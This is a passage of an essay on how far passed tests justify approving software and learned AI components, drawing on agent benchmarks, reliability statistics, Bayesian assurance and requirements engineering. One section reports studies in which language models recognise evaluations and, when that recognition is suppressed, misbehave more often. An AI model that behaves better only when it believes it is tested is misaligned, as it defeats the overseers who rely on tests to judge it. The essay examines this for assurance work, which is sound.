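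The necessary length of the tests depends on how many states the program can have. If an engineer knows that it has at most k states, she can reach any reachable state within k − 1 months. A program that ever sends a notice must therefore send one in some sequence of k months. With three states there are 2³ = 8 sequences to try, and with ten there are 1,024. If she knows no limit, she can never finish, because the program might send its first notice after one more missed bill than she has tested. Ali and colleagues point out more generally that a finite number of tests can't establish with certainty that a learned automaton is correct, although a complete and finite set of tests exists if we assume a bound on the number of states.

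An engineer might get that bound from the source code or the size of the program's memory, but can't get it from the tests. With the bound, the automaton reliably predicts what the program will do for sequences of any length, provided the list of inputs is complete and the program doesn't change. But the automaton only describes what the program does, so the company must still decide whether three missed bills is the right number.

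### Generated worlds for AI agents

Testing AI agents on real customers would be expensive and risky, so testers generate simulated environments in which an agent can read email, book meetings and place orders. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) produced 1,040 of these environments for about 80 dollars in model fees. Each has a task in plain language, a set of tools the agent may use and a weighted list of checks for scoring the agent. An email server in such an environment is a stand-in program with invented messages. Many of the checks read the server's log, so an agent gets no credit for an email it only claims to have sent.

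ClawEnvKit checks each world in three ways before accepting it. A format check looks for missing fields and contradictions, such as a safety rule against an action that the scoring requires. A coverage check confirms that everything the user asked for appears somewhere in the world. A feasibility check uses a single call to a language model to judge whether an agent could complete the task. The tool regenerates a failing world up to three times and discards it if it still fails. All 1,040 published worlds pass ClawEnvKit's own validator, as expected, since the tool removes worlds that fail.

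Other teams have stronger evidence that their worlds can be solved. ARC-AGI-3's designers gave each game to ten members of the public and considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level, independently and without having seen the game before. The claim that humans can solve all the games therefore means that at least two people in ten solved each one, though six or more solved many of them. Wang and colleagues test each generated room by running a robot program known to be correct, and count the room as valid if a simulator reports no fault. To check these automatic verdicts, they gave 110 rooms to human judges who knew neither the verdict nor which tool had made the room. The judges agreed with the automatic verdict on 109 rooms (99.09 per cent), with 89 judged valid and 20 invalid.

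In the one disagreement, the checker passed a room that the human judges rejected because it only partly matched the task description. The team sided with the checker because the room was good enough to test the situation the tool had built it for. The judges looked only for the objects the task needed and for violations of its explicit conditions, so near-perfect agreement is good evidence that the checker can replace a person for this check. It doesn't show whether the rooms resemble real homes, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that general physics simulators would give a more faithful evaluation than the one they used.

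A world can be solvable and physically sound and still be a poor test. All of Holodeck's rooms obeyed the physical rules, with no overlapping furniture and no objects outside the walls. But with DeepSeek-v3.2 they exposed only 37 of the 150 planted faults, compared with LogicEnvGen's 139, because Holodeck had no way to vary the conditions that matter to the task. ARC-AGI-3 guards against repetition by checking whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games are probably too alike.

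*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) added human judgement at a later stage. Its worlds put two values in conflict, and the benchmark records which one an AI agent favours. One automatic agent tests each world by pursuing both legitimate goals and unsafe or forbidden ones, and another repairs the defects this reveals. This process produced 450 worlds. Psychologists then judged whether each was faithful to its source, plausible and internally consistent. This audit and the removal of near-duplicates across subject areas left 394 worlds. The psychologists at least considered realism, though an expert's opinion that a scenario is plausible is weaker evidence than comparing the scenario with the setting where the agent will be used.

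Comparisons of generated worlds with real systems seem to be rare. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), divides the quality of generated worlds into correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity. It finds that methods for checking correctness are well established but that the other three qualities are under-researched. In ProEvolve's evaluation, the simulated shops average 4.76 out of 5 for "reality", but another language model gave the scores, and an appendix explains that they concern whether each change to a shop is plausible. The evaluation did not include a comparison with a real shop's records.

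Small choices in a generated world can also shape the result. ClawEnvKit makes a quarter of the calls to its services fail at random, to see whether agents recover, and scores each run as

R = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness),

where safety is 1 or 0 and robustness is the share of these errors from which the agent recovered. Every model and every surrounding software framework in the published results scored 100 per cent for robustness. This part of the formula therefore adds about 20 points to every run that passes the safety check and does nothing to separate one agent from another. A real email server might be down for an hour at a time, and the score is no guide to how an agent would cope with that.

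A score also does not automatically carry over from one set of worlds to another, even when the same tool generated both. A table in *ClawEnvKit* shows that the model MiniMax M2.5 scored 43.6 on the full set of worlds and 51.4 on a smaller set of 104. A sister model, M2.7, beat M2.5 on the full set but lost to it on the smaller one, so a buyer's choice between them would depend on which set was used. *ClawEnvKit* nevertheless states that results on the two sets differ by less than 2 per cent, which its own table contradicts.

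A model's test results also depend on the software around it, known as a *harness*. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three public ARC-AGI-3 games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers could not see at the time. In a variant of one game, one harness raised the score of the model Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent. In another game, the model scored 0 with or without it. Dong and colleagues found that an agent's apparent values also change with the harness. The result of an automated audit of a language model's behaviour therefore applies to the model in a particular harness, under a particular judge. An official who means to approve the same model in different software needs some reason to think the result will hold there.

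### When an artifact becomes part of a theory

Suppose the manufacturer's search finds 40 simulated pictures in which the camera network misplaces the centreline by more than half a metre. In all 40, the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon. An engineer suspects that low sun weakens the contrast on which the network relies. The pictures are counterexamples to the claim that the estimate is always within half a metre, but they need several additions before they can contribute to a system theory.

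The engineer has to give it a scope, such as dry taxiways with yellow paint at the named airport. If the search never varied surface wetness, she can't include rain in that scope just because no failure involved it.

She also has to record its provenance, meaning which version of the network she tested, which simulator and search tool she used, and whether the developers had already trained the network on similar scenarios. The last point matters because good results on familiar scenarios are weak evidence about unfamiliar ones, but it can be hard to establish. The ARC Prize Foundation gave Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles from an earlier benchmark as grids of numbers. In its reasoning, the model referred to the colours that the benchmark assigns to those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. The Foundation concluded that the model's training had probably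 included much of the benchmark's data.

The oracle must be independent of the system under test. The engineer's oracle is independent because the true distance comes from the simulator. It would not be if she had labelled the pictures with an earlier version of the same network, which might share its mistakes. The oracle in ClawEnvKit's worlds is less independent, because one language model writes both the task and the checks, and another's judgement can account for up to 55 per cent of the completion score. If the first model misinterprets what the user wanted, its checks may reward the same misinterpretation.

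Finally, the engineer has to make a claim that goes beyond the 40 pictures. She might claim that, within the stated scope, the error stays below half a metre whenever the sun is at least 10 degrees up. If she is right about contrast, errors on a paler yellow line should begin with the sun higher in the sky. She can test this by repainting the line in the simulator. If the errors still begin at 10 degrees, her explanation is probably wrong, even though the 40 pictures are still accurate records.

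## What passed tests say about cases not tested

The engineer's claim about low sun covers pictures that nobody has taken yet, and every approval depends on claims of that kind. The head of billing has little interest in the 140 invented payments in her test file. She wants to know what the program will do with the payments that arrive on Monday, and to get there from 140 passes she needs four premises:

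1. The tests represent the use. The payments in the file are like the ones her customers make.
2. The verdicts are right. Where a test passed, the program did what the company wants.
3. The system behaves in use as it did under test.
4. The results carry over from the cases tested to the cases not tested.

The 140 passes can't establish any of these, because she could get the same results even if one were false. The file might contain only customers who pay in full. The expected values might come from the program itself. The test database might hold 50 customers and the real one 200,000, so that a search which finished instantly in the tests runs out of time on Monday. And even if the 140 payments were perfectly representative of a year's business, the program might mishandle a payment that wasn't among them. Asking the agent for 1,400 tests wouldn't change any of this.

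### When success would imply correctness

In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart gave two conditions that together would let passing tests prove a program correct. Both conditions apply to the rule used to choose test sets, such as "include at least one full payment and one partial payment". A rule is *reliable* for a program if the program either passes every test set that obeys the rule or fails every one. A rule is *valid* if, whenever the program is faulty, at least one test set that obeys the rule exposes the fault.

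If a rule for choosing test sets is both reliable and valid, passing one set is enough to show that a program is correct. Because the rule is reliable, a program that passes one set would pass them all. Because the rule is valid, a faulty program would fail at least one set, so a program that passes them all must be correct.

The theorem is sound, but using it requires first showing that a rule has both properties. *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), a survey of the field, reports William Howden's finding that no computable rule satisfies both requirements. It also reports Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand's finding that, for any given program, every rule is reliable or valid. If a rule is not valid, the program has a fault that no permitted test set exposes. The program therefore passes every permitted test set, which makes the rule reliable. A rule that tests only full payments is reliable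 in this sense for the water company's program, because it can never find the mistake about disputed bills.

A later line of work accepts that testers must assume something and asks them to write it down. Bernot (1992), in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, argues that a test set means nothing without an oracle and a set of hypotheses about the program. He looks for combinations that satisfy

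hypotheses + success of the tests ⇔ correctness.

The stronger the hypotheses a tester makes about a program, the fewer tests the tester needs. A tester who assumes the program is correct needs none, while one who makes the weakest hypotheses must run every case the specification covers, usually an infinite number. Gaudel and Le Gall (2008), in *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications*, point out that even exhaustive testing requires assuming that the program is deterministic and that its results don't depend on hidden internal state. Otherwise the program could pass every test and later fail on the same inputs.

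Bernot, Marie-Claude Gaudel and Bruno Marre described two common kinds of hypothesis between the extremes. Under a *uniformity hypothesis*, a program that is right for one input in a given range is right for every input in that range. Under a *regularity hypothesis*, a program that is right for every input up to a certain size is right for larger ones too.

Suppose part of the billing program works out what remains on a bill after a payment, and the specification is simply that the balance equals the bill minus the payment. The program does this in two steps:

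    stored  = payment in pence, kept in 16 bits
    balance = bill in pence − stored

A tester adopts the uniformity hypothesis that the program treats all payments from a penny up to the amount of the bill alike. One test is then enough, so she pays £30 towards a bill of £60, and the program correctly returns a balance of £30. But the program stores the payment in pence as a 16-bit number, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. A payment of £400, or 40,000 pence, wraps round to 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536. If a customer pays £400 towards a bill of £500, the program returns a balance of £755.36. Within the tester's range, the program is right for payments up to £327.67 and wrong for all larger ones.

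Nothing in the specification suggests dividing the payments at £327.67. Only someone who knows how the program stores payments would think of it. She would replace the single hypothesis with two and run a test on each side of that amount. A regularity hypothesis can fail for a similar reason. If the program reserves space for twelve unpaid bills, it may pass every test with up to three bills and lose the thirteenth.

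Gaudel and Le Gall note that a tester can check some hypotheses by analysing the source code. For the camera network, a uniformity hypothesis might treat all pictures with the same sun height, paint wear and aircraft position as alike, but nothing in the source code gives a reason to expect the network to do so. Engineers who have seen a bridge carry 40 tonnes can usually assume that it will also carry 39. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warn that software lacks this continuity, because its failures come from particular combinations of events and seldom from too much of one identifiable stress.

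### What a clean record is worth

Statistics offers a way round the fourth premise for a decider who can tolerate some failures. Suppose a tester draws n cases at random from actual use, the outcomes are independent, and the system fails on none of them. If its true chance of failing on a case is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out, at the usual 95 per cent level, any p that would have given a clean record less than one time in twenty. The limit comes from

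(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so p is about 3/n. If the manufacturer's 10,000 taxi runs without a serious deviation were a random sample of real taxiing, they would put the rate below about 3 in 10,000. At an airport with 300 such runs a day, that still allows a serious deviation about every eleven days.

Random sampling supplies the first premise here, and it is harder than it sounds. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say it requires an accurate account of how often each situation occurs in use, correct sampling from that account, equipment that reproduces the real surroundings, and a correct oracle. The 140 billing tests are not a random sample, because the agent picked them. If they had been, they would have put the error rate below about 2 per cent.

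Tests can also be dependent without anyone noticing. If the camera takes ten pictures a second, fifty successive pictures show nearly the same stretch of taxiway in the same light, so they are closer to one trial than to fifty. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, work out what an assessor may conclude when the outcome of one test can affect the chance of the next outcome.

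Testing cannot practically show that the most dangerous failures are rare enough. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of one type, which Bloomfield and Rushby translate into about one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Ten thousand aircraft flying without pause would need 34 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated that a single system that only just met a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure.

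Littlewood and Strigini arrive at much the same place by a different calculation. An observer who starts in complete ignorance and sees t₀ hours without failure should put the chance of surviving another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. The chance of a million is about one in a thousand.

Engineers can repair each fault that testing reveals and project the improvement forward, but reaching a very low failure rate this way can still take decades of testing. Butler and Finelli tried this method on a program whose failure rate had fallen with each repair, and estimated that it would need about 17 repairs to reach the aviation target. Even for a very slow system that handled one input a minute, with tests that ran a thousand times faster, finding the last fault alone would take about 42 years. The rarest faults take the longest to find,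 and in some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution.

Engineers can also have several teams write the same program, run the versions together, and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million executions and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about 3 times in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that showing independence at such low rates would take as much testing as showing the original claim directly.

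### What knowledge of the design adds

Aircraft do get approved, so approval must rest on something besides testing. Engineers examine the design closely enough to believe that it probably has no dangerous fault, and a surprisingly short period of operation without failures then adds a lot of confidence. *Conservative Bayesian inference* is a method for calculating how much. It combines a probability held beforehand, the *prior*, with the operating record, and assumes the worst about anything the assessor doesn't know.

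Let P be the prior probability that the component has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, let x be its chance of getting through a certain period, say a year, without failing. Its chance of getting through two such years is then x². The component has just survived one year. Its chance of surviving the next is the chance of surviving both divided by the chance of surviving the first:

R = (P + (1 − P)x²) / (P + (1 − P)x).

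Nobody knows x. With P = 0.9, three possible values give these results:

| Chance that a faulty component survives a year (x) | Chance that this component survives the next year (R) |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99.9% |
| 0.50 | 97.4% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% |

The two ends come out well for different reasons. If the fault rarely causes a failure, the component will probably survive next year as well. If the fault nearly always causes one, a faulty component would almost certainly have failed already, so the survivor is probably sound. The danger lies in between, and calculus finds the worst point at x = √P / (1 + √P), where

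R = 2√P / (1 + √P).

For P = 0.9, the chance of a second clean year is at least 97.4 per cent, whatever the failure rate of a faulty component. Spreading the assessor's belief over many values of x can't lower this minimum, because the average of x² is never smaller than the square of the average of x. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) proves the general result for past and future periods of any length.

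The guarantee drops to 82.8 per cent when P = 0.5. It disappears when P = 0, because R then equals x, which can be arbitrarily close to zero, and the system may have survived the year only by luck. Littlewood and Strigini got their even chance by representing ignorance in a particular way, and an assessor who refuses to assume even that has no useful bound.

The guarantee weakens slowly as the prediction covers a longer future. With P = 0.9, the same formula gives nearly 93 per cent for a future ten times as long as the clean record, and 90 per cent for an unlimited future. That still leaves a real risk. Rushby points out in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* that if an authority approved ten aircraft types on a prior of 0.9, it should expect one of them to have a fault.

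So the result depends on where the 0.9 comes from. It can't come from the clean year, because the calculation has already used that evidence. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest it could come from experience of what a verification method catches, or from similar products that the same organisation made by the same process. For someone who started with no view about the process, a formula in Littlewood and Strigini gives 11/12, or about 92 per cent, after ten successes in ten earlier projects. But Littlewood and Strigini doubt that engineers can measure how similar one software project is to another. Strigini and Povyakalo also concede that nobody can be certain the ten earlier products had no faults.

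Rushby would have an assessor base the prior on requirements, a visible design and development records, and a learned component falls short on all three. A record of where the training pictures came from doesn't show that a network has no dangerous fault. The official can't enter 0.9 in the formula just because it would give a convenient answer of 97 per cent. For most learned components 0.9 would be wrong anyway, since they do make mistakes. In the manufacturer's own test, the network gave a bad estimate for 50 pictures in 5,000, so her prior would have to concern the whole aircraft and how its controller copes with bad estimates.

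One dangerous failure also undoes the argument, because the probability that the system has no fault drops to zero. If the assessor assumes the worst about everything else, she must then expect frequent failures. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a merit because it matches engineering practice, which is to withdraw the product, find the fault and start again. For driverless cars, which do fail in operation, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a version of the method that starts from confidence in a low failure rate and can take failures into account.

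### Systems that behave differently under test

All these calculations assume the third premise, which a system can violate without anyone intending it. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that the generators of a Boeing 787 could shut down together if their control units had been running for 248 days without a break, because a software counter would then overflow. Every test shorter than 248 days would have passed, however many copies Boeing ran. An engineer who knew the size of the counter could have worked out when it would overflow with simple arithmetic.

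Other systems are designed to violate the premise. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the conditions of an emissions test and reduced their emissions only then. Gaudel and Le Gall allow for such cases, noting that a "diabolic" system may pass a set of tests and fail later.

Language models can come to do something similar without anyone programming them to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the human baseline was 92 per cent.

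Recognising a test matters only if it changes behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers found patterns inside the model that went with recognising an artificial scenario, suppressed them, and reran the safety tests. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the recognition itself, although suppressing the patterns may have disturbed other things too. Both results concern models from 2025, so anyone deciding whether to accept a newer model would need new results. They show that a language model's passing a safety test has at least two possible explanations: it behaves well generally, or it behaves better when it thinks it is being tested.

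More tests of the same kind can't separate the two. A tester can instead make the tests harder to recognise, for instance by replaying real requests, look inside the model as Anthropic did, or watch what the model does in service. The taxiing network has no memory and no random element, so it gives the same estimate for the same picture whether or not anyone is testing it. The official's worry there is the first premise, since real pictures may differ from the test ones. An AI agent that keeps notes between tasks can respond differently to the same input, and researchers have paid little attention to how such an agent's behaviour changes over time. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 262 papers on validating agents by their main concern, with 105 under behaviour and only 14 under whether a result stays valid over time.

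### The case for trusting the record

Medicine accepts drugs without a settled theory of how they work. Lithium has stabilized the moods of people with bipolar disorder for decades, though pharmacologists still disagree about how it does so. US law requires a drug's maker to show through adequate and well-controlled studies that the drug is effective, but not to explain why.

Doctors also have good reason to distrust explanations. In the 1980s many of them gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular beats were a warning of sudden death. The reasoning was explicit and plausible, and the drugs did suppress the beats. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more patients died on two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, than on a placebo. Similarly, an official who refuses to accept a well-tested network without a theory of it might approve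 a worse network with a more persuasive theory.

Operators of driverless cars can make a similar case with better data than any laboratory could give them. In a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kusano and colleagues examined 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human at the wheel. The cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The researchers work for Waymo, but they counted crashes that the company must report to the government. This is strong evidence for a city deciding whether to let the service continue. The first premise holds for those streets because the cars drove the miles in real use. The third holds because the test was the service itself, and hardly anybody disputes whether a serious crash occurred.

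I would not ask such a city to wait for a theory of the car's neural networks before it counted those crashes.

 Deaths are another matter, because they are so much rarer. Human drivers in the United States have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, by Bloomfield and Rushby's figures. Over 56.7 million miles, cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about 0.6, so they would have a better than even chance of having none. The 3/n rule gives the clean experience that different claims need:

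| Claimed limit | Clean experience needed | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wrong credit in 1,000 payments | 3,000 payments | Some weeks of checking by hand |
| 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, about the human rate | 300 million miles | A large driverless fleet |
| 1 fatal accident per 10 billion miles, a hundred times better | 30 billion miles | A hundred times as much driving |
| 1 catastrophic failure per billion flying hours | 3 billion hours | 10,000 aircraft in the air for 34 years |

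The head of billing is on the top row, and a trial would work well for her. She could run the program alongside her staff, draw 3,000 real payments at random and have the staff check each result. Their judgments would be better than those in the test file because they know the rule about disputed bills. If they found no errors, she could conclude that the error rate was below 1 in 1,000 without anyone reading the code. But suppose that only one payment in 10,000 is a partial payment from a customer with a disputed bill. The sample would have a 74 per cent chance of containing none. The limit on the overall error rate would be correct, but the program would still wrong every such customer. She could sample those customers separately only if she knew that they mattered.

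Drug trials choose at random which volunteers get the drug, so the two groups differ only by luck and by the treatment. Doctors can then measure the drug's effect without knowing its mechanism. But random assignment doesn't make the volunteers resemble the patients who will take the drug later, so regulators keep collecting reports of harm after approval.

### Monitoring, staged release and updates

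Monitoring can replace some of the premises with observation if the log contains enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a checker that can override a driverless car's planned move. The checker can fail by stepping in needlessly or by not stepping in when it should. If the log records only that it failed, an assessor who tries to be careful may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. It is also difficult to judge whether the checker was right to step in. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the assessor needs a model of the other traffic to work out what would have happened otherwise.

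Releasing a system in stages limits how much confidence is needed at each stage. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an aircraft type needs assurance for a billion hours over its life, but the few aircraft in service in the first year might fly only 100,000. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing can support that first year, and each failure-free year then supports one with more flying hours. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, accepts this scheme when there is justified prior confidence, but objects when it rests only on tests and accumulating experience. He also notes that the earliest users bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the risk is tolerable at every stage and that experience only lowers the estimated risk, but their reply depends on the prior confidence. Without it, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet that doubles its total hours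 each year has only an even chance of getting through each year without a failure. Staged release without prior confidence therefore suits failures that people can notice and correct, such as a misapplied payment, but not fatal crashes.

Both methods also require the system to stay the same. The comparison with medicine fails here, because a lithium tablet has the same active ingredient from year to year, whereas a manufacturer can send new software to a whole fleet overnight. Strigini and Povyakalo treat a repaired program as a new product with a new prior. Littlewood and Strigini add that a bad repair can do unlimited harm, so a corrected program may be less reliable than before. If the manufacturer retrained the camera network every month for a year while collecting its 10,000 runs, each version would have only about 830 runs. The limit for the current version would then be about 1 in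 280, compared with 1 in 3,300 for the pooled record.

Salako and Muhammad cite work that applies evidence from an old version of a system to a new one, on the assumption that the new version is an improvement. An engineer can defend that assumption if the update corrects one line of code and she can show which results depend on that line. But retraining may alter every weight in a network, and a higher score on the same 5,000 pictures would not show that the new version is at least as good on other pictures.

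## Requirements, specifications and tests used in their place

Nobody can count a system's failures without a statement of what the system is supposed to achieve. In the 1990s the software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave divided that statement into parts that people can check separately. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) distinguishes the machine (a computer with its program) from the environment (the part of the world where the machine will have its effects). Customers care about the environment. A lift passenger, for example, wants the car to stop level with the floor and has no interest in the controller's memory. Zave even calls the environment "the only thing" when it comes to requirements.

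Their scheme has three parts:

- A *requirement* (R) is a condition that somebody wants to hold in the environment.
- A *specification* (S) is a condition on the events and states that the machine shares with the environment, such as sensor signals and motor commands.
- The *world assumptions* (W) describe how the environment behaves whatever the program does.

The parts fit together if

W, S ⊢ R,

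which means that anyone can deduce R from W and S without knowing anything else about the environment. In Jackson's lift, the sensor at each floor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and a car rises another 8 inches after its motor stops. Those facts belong to W. If S tells the controller to stop the motor as soon as the sensor comes on, the car will halt a quarter of an inch below the floor. But if worn machinery lets the car rise only 5 inches, it will halt 3.25 inches too low, even though the controller has done exactly what S requires.

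### The aircraft that could not reverse its engines

Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. They are dangerous in flight. One deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand in 1991, and all 223 people on board died. Designers therefore make the software block the reversers until the aircraft is on the ground, which the software has to infer from sensors.

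Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach a version of Jackson's best-known example, in which the software treats turning wheels as the sign that an aircraft is on the ground. The aircraft lands on a wet runway and its wheels slide on a film of water without turning, so the pilot can't engage reverse thrust. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, links the example to an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, but writes only that the accident "might have resulted" from the assumption about the wheels.

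The official accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) put online, describes a different lock, in which the A320's reversers worked only when both main landing-gear legs were compressed with a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. The table shows both versions in the scheme.

| | Textbook version | Version based on the accident report |
|---|---|---|
| R | Reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway | The same |
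| W | The aircraft is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning; the sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning | The aircraft is moving on the runway if and only if both main legs are compressed |
| S | Allow reverse thrust if and only if pulses arrive | Allow reverse thrust if and only if both legs register compression |
| What happened | The wheels slid without turning | One leg touched down nine seconds before the other |

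At Warsaw the right wheels touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway, and the crew selected full reverse four seconds later. The left leg did not register contact for another five seconds, during which the aircraft covered about 410 metres with its reversers locked. It left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died. The lock was one of several causes. Water on the runway weakened the braking, and the wheel brakes began to work only about four seconds after the left wheels touched. The crew had also landed fast, with a tailwind, and had not broken off the landing.

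In both versions, the software met S and R follows from W and S, but W was false. An engineer could defend the lock by rewriting R so that reverse thrust is available only when the aircraft is *firmly* on the ground. W would then be true, and R would be at fault, because the pilots needed to slow down before both legs had settled. People can therefore agree on every fact about the accident and still disagree about which part failed.

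When R doesn't follow, Godfrey and colleagues suggest strengthening S, strengthening W or weakening R. Strengthening W is tempting because it only requires writing down another assumption. A designer could assume that both main legs always touch down together and so deduce R without making any landing safer.

For the water company, R might be that no customer pays a disputed charge before the company has ruled on it. S could be that the program skips any bill marked as disputed in the database. R then follows only if W includes the assumption that staff mark every dispute before the next payment arrives.

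### What a specification can be for a pedestrian detector

The main requirement for a car's pedestrian detector is easy to state: the car must not hit people. But the detector receives pixels from a camera and sends a signal towards the brakes. A specification S in Jackson's strict sense would have to state which arrangements of pixels call for braking, and nobody can write that rule.

"Signal when there is a pedestrian ahead" describes the street rather than the detector's input. Likewise, the taxiing network's working specification requires its estimate to lie within half a metre of the true distance, which appears nowhere in the pixels. A tester who can measure the distance another way can use this specification to find errors in the network's estimates, but a programmer can't build a network from it.

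It is also unclear whether "pedestrian" includes a child on a scooter or a man climbing out of a parked van. Jackson advises engineers to build their descriptions from terms that people can apply reliably. He rejects "flight" as a basic term for an airline's software because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is still a flight, or whether two planes can fly the same one.

Engineers can specify part of the task and leave the rest open. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a proposal by Rahimi and colleagues to require that a detector recognise people on foot, on scooters and in wheelchairs. Berry doubts that this is easier to check than a requirement to locate pedestrians to within half a metre. The list gives testers some categories to cover, but omitting a category can be fatal. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg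 as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and that its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

A partial specification can also state a fact that every correct set of answers must respect. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second can't move sideways by more than half a metre in a tenth of a second, so the network's estimates shouldn't change by much more than that between pictures taken a tenth of a second apart. A tool can check this without knowing the true distance, but a network that always returned zero would also pass.

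Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, start from what people can see. They tested about 2,000 people on pictures altered in eight ways, to find out how much alteration people tolerate before their answers change. A network should tolerate as much. In its simplest form, the requirement for a network f, a picture x and a tolerable alteration T is

f(T(x)) = f(x).

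If light mist doesn't stop people from seeing a pedestrian, it shouldn't change the detector's answer. But a detector that misses the pedestrian in both clear air and mist also meets this requirement, so engineers need a separate requirement that it detect pedestrians in clear images.

The requirement also can't apply to every picture. Someone could turn a photograph of a pedestrian into one of an empty road through thousands of changes, each too small to notice. If none of these changes may alter the detector's answer, the detector must give the same answer for the pedestrian and the empty road. Engineers can avoid this by measuring every change from a fixed set of clear photographs, but the requirement then covers only those photographs and altered copies of them.

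Berry proposes comparing the system's error rates with those of people doing the same task. *Recall* is the share of the correct items that a system finds, and *precision* is the share of the items it returns that are correct. In his example, 200 of 1,000 pictures contain a stop sign. A program returns 400 pictures, of which 190 contain one, so its recall is 95 per cent and its precision 47.5 per cent. That may be good enough for collecting training pictures, since people can check 400 pictures faster than 1,000. In a car, the same precision would cause many needless stops and perhaps rear-end collisions. Berry therefore includes the context of use in the specification, along with the measures and their acceptable values.

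For the car, he would accept a system whose recall and precision match those of people, because it would then have no more accidents than they do. But equal recall and precision don't guarantee this. If 100 junctions each have one stop sign and 50 cars a day, human drivers who miss 1 per cent of the signs at random will miss about 50 a day, or one every two days at each junction. A network that always recognises 99 of the signs and never recognises the other will also miss 50 a day, but all at the same junction. Both have a recall of 99 per cent, yet anyone who regularly uses that junction is in far more danger from the network.

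Berry also counts the training data as part of S. This is useful because a mislabelled picture then becomes a fault in the specification that somebody has to find and correct. If labellers have marked people pushing bicycles as cyclists, a reviewer can object before any car is on the road. But the data cover only the pictures they contain, and they change whenever the manufacturer retrains. If the manufacturer adds 500 pictures after a failure, it changes both the component and the standard for judging it, and the official can no longer tell whether the old component met the old standard unless somebody kept a copy.

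Berry accepts that W must then include the assumption that the data are true and representative. That assumption can be false, as the one about the landing gear was. Observation is then needed to determine whether a learned component meets such an S, as it already was for W and R.

### Proved properties and an unsafe system

These difficulties largely disappear when a network's inputs are already measurements. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype stored its advice in a very large table, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. Engineers can write exact conditions on these inputs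 and outputs.

*Reluplex* (2017) presents a method for proving that a network meets such a condition for every input in a range, and tests it on the ACAS Xu networks. Most of the arithmetic in these networks consists of sums, which are easy to reason about. The difficulty comes from the *ReLU*, a step that replaces a negative number with zero and leaves other numbers alone. Take a network with a single ReLU that computes

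y = 3 − max(0, x),

and suppose an engineer claims that y is at least 1 whenever x lies between −1 and 2. If x is zero or less, y is 3. If x is positive, y is 3 − x, which is at least 1. Two cases therefore settle the claim for infinitely many inputs.

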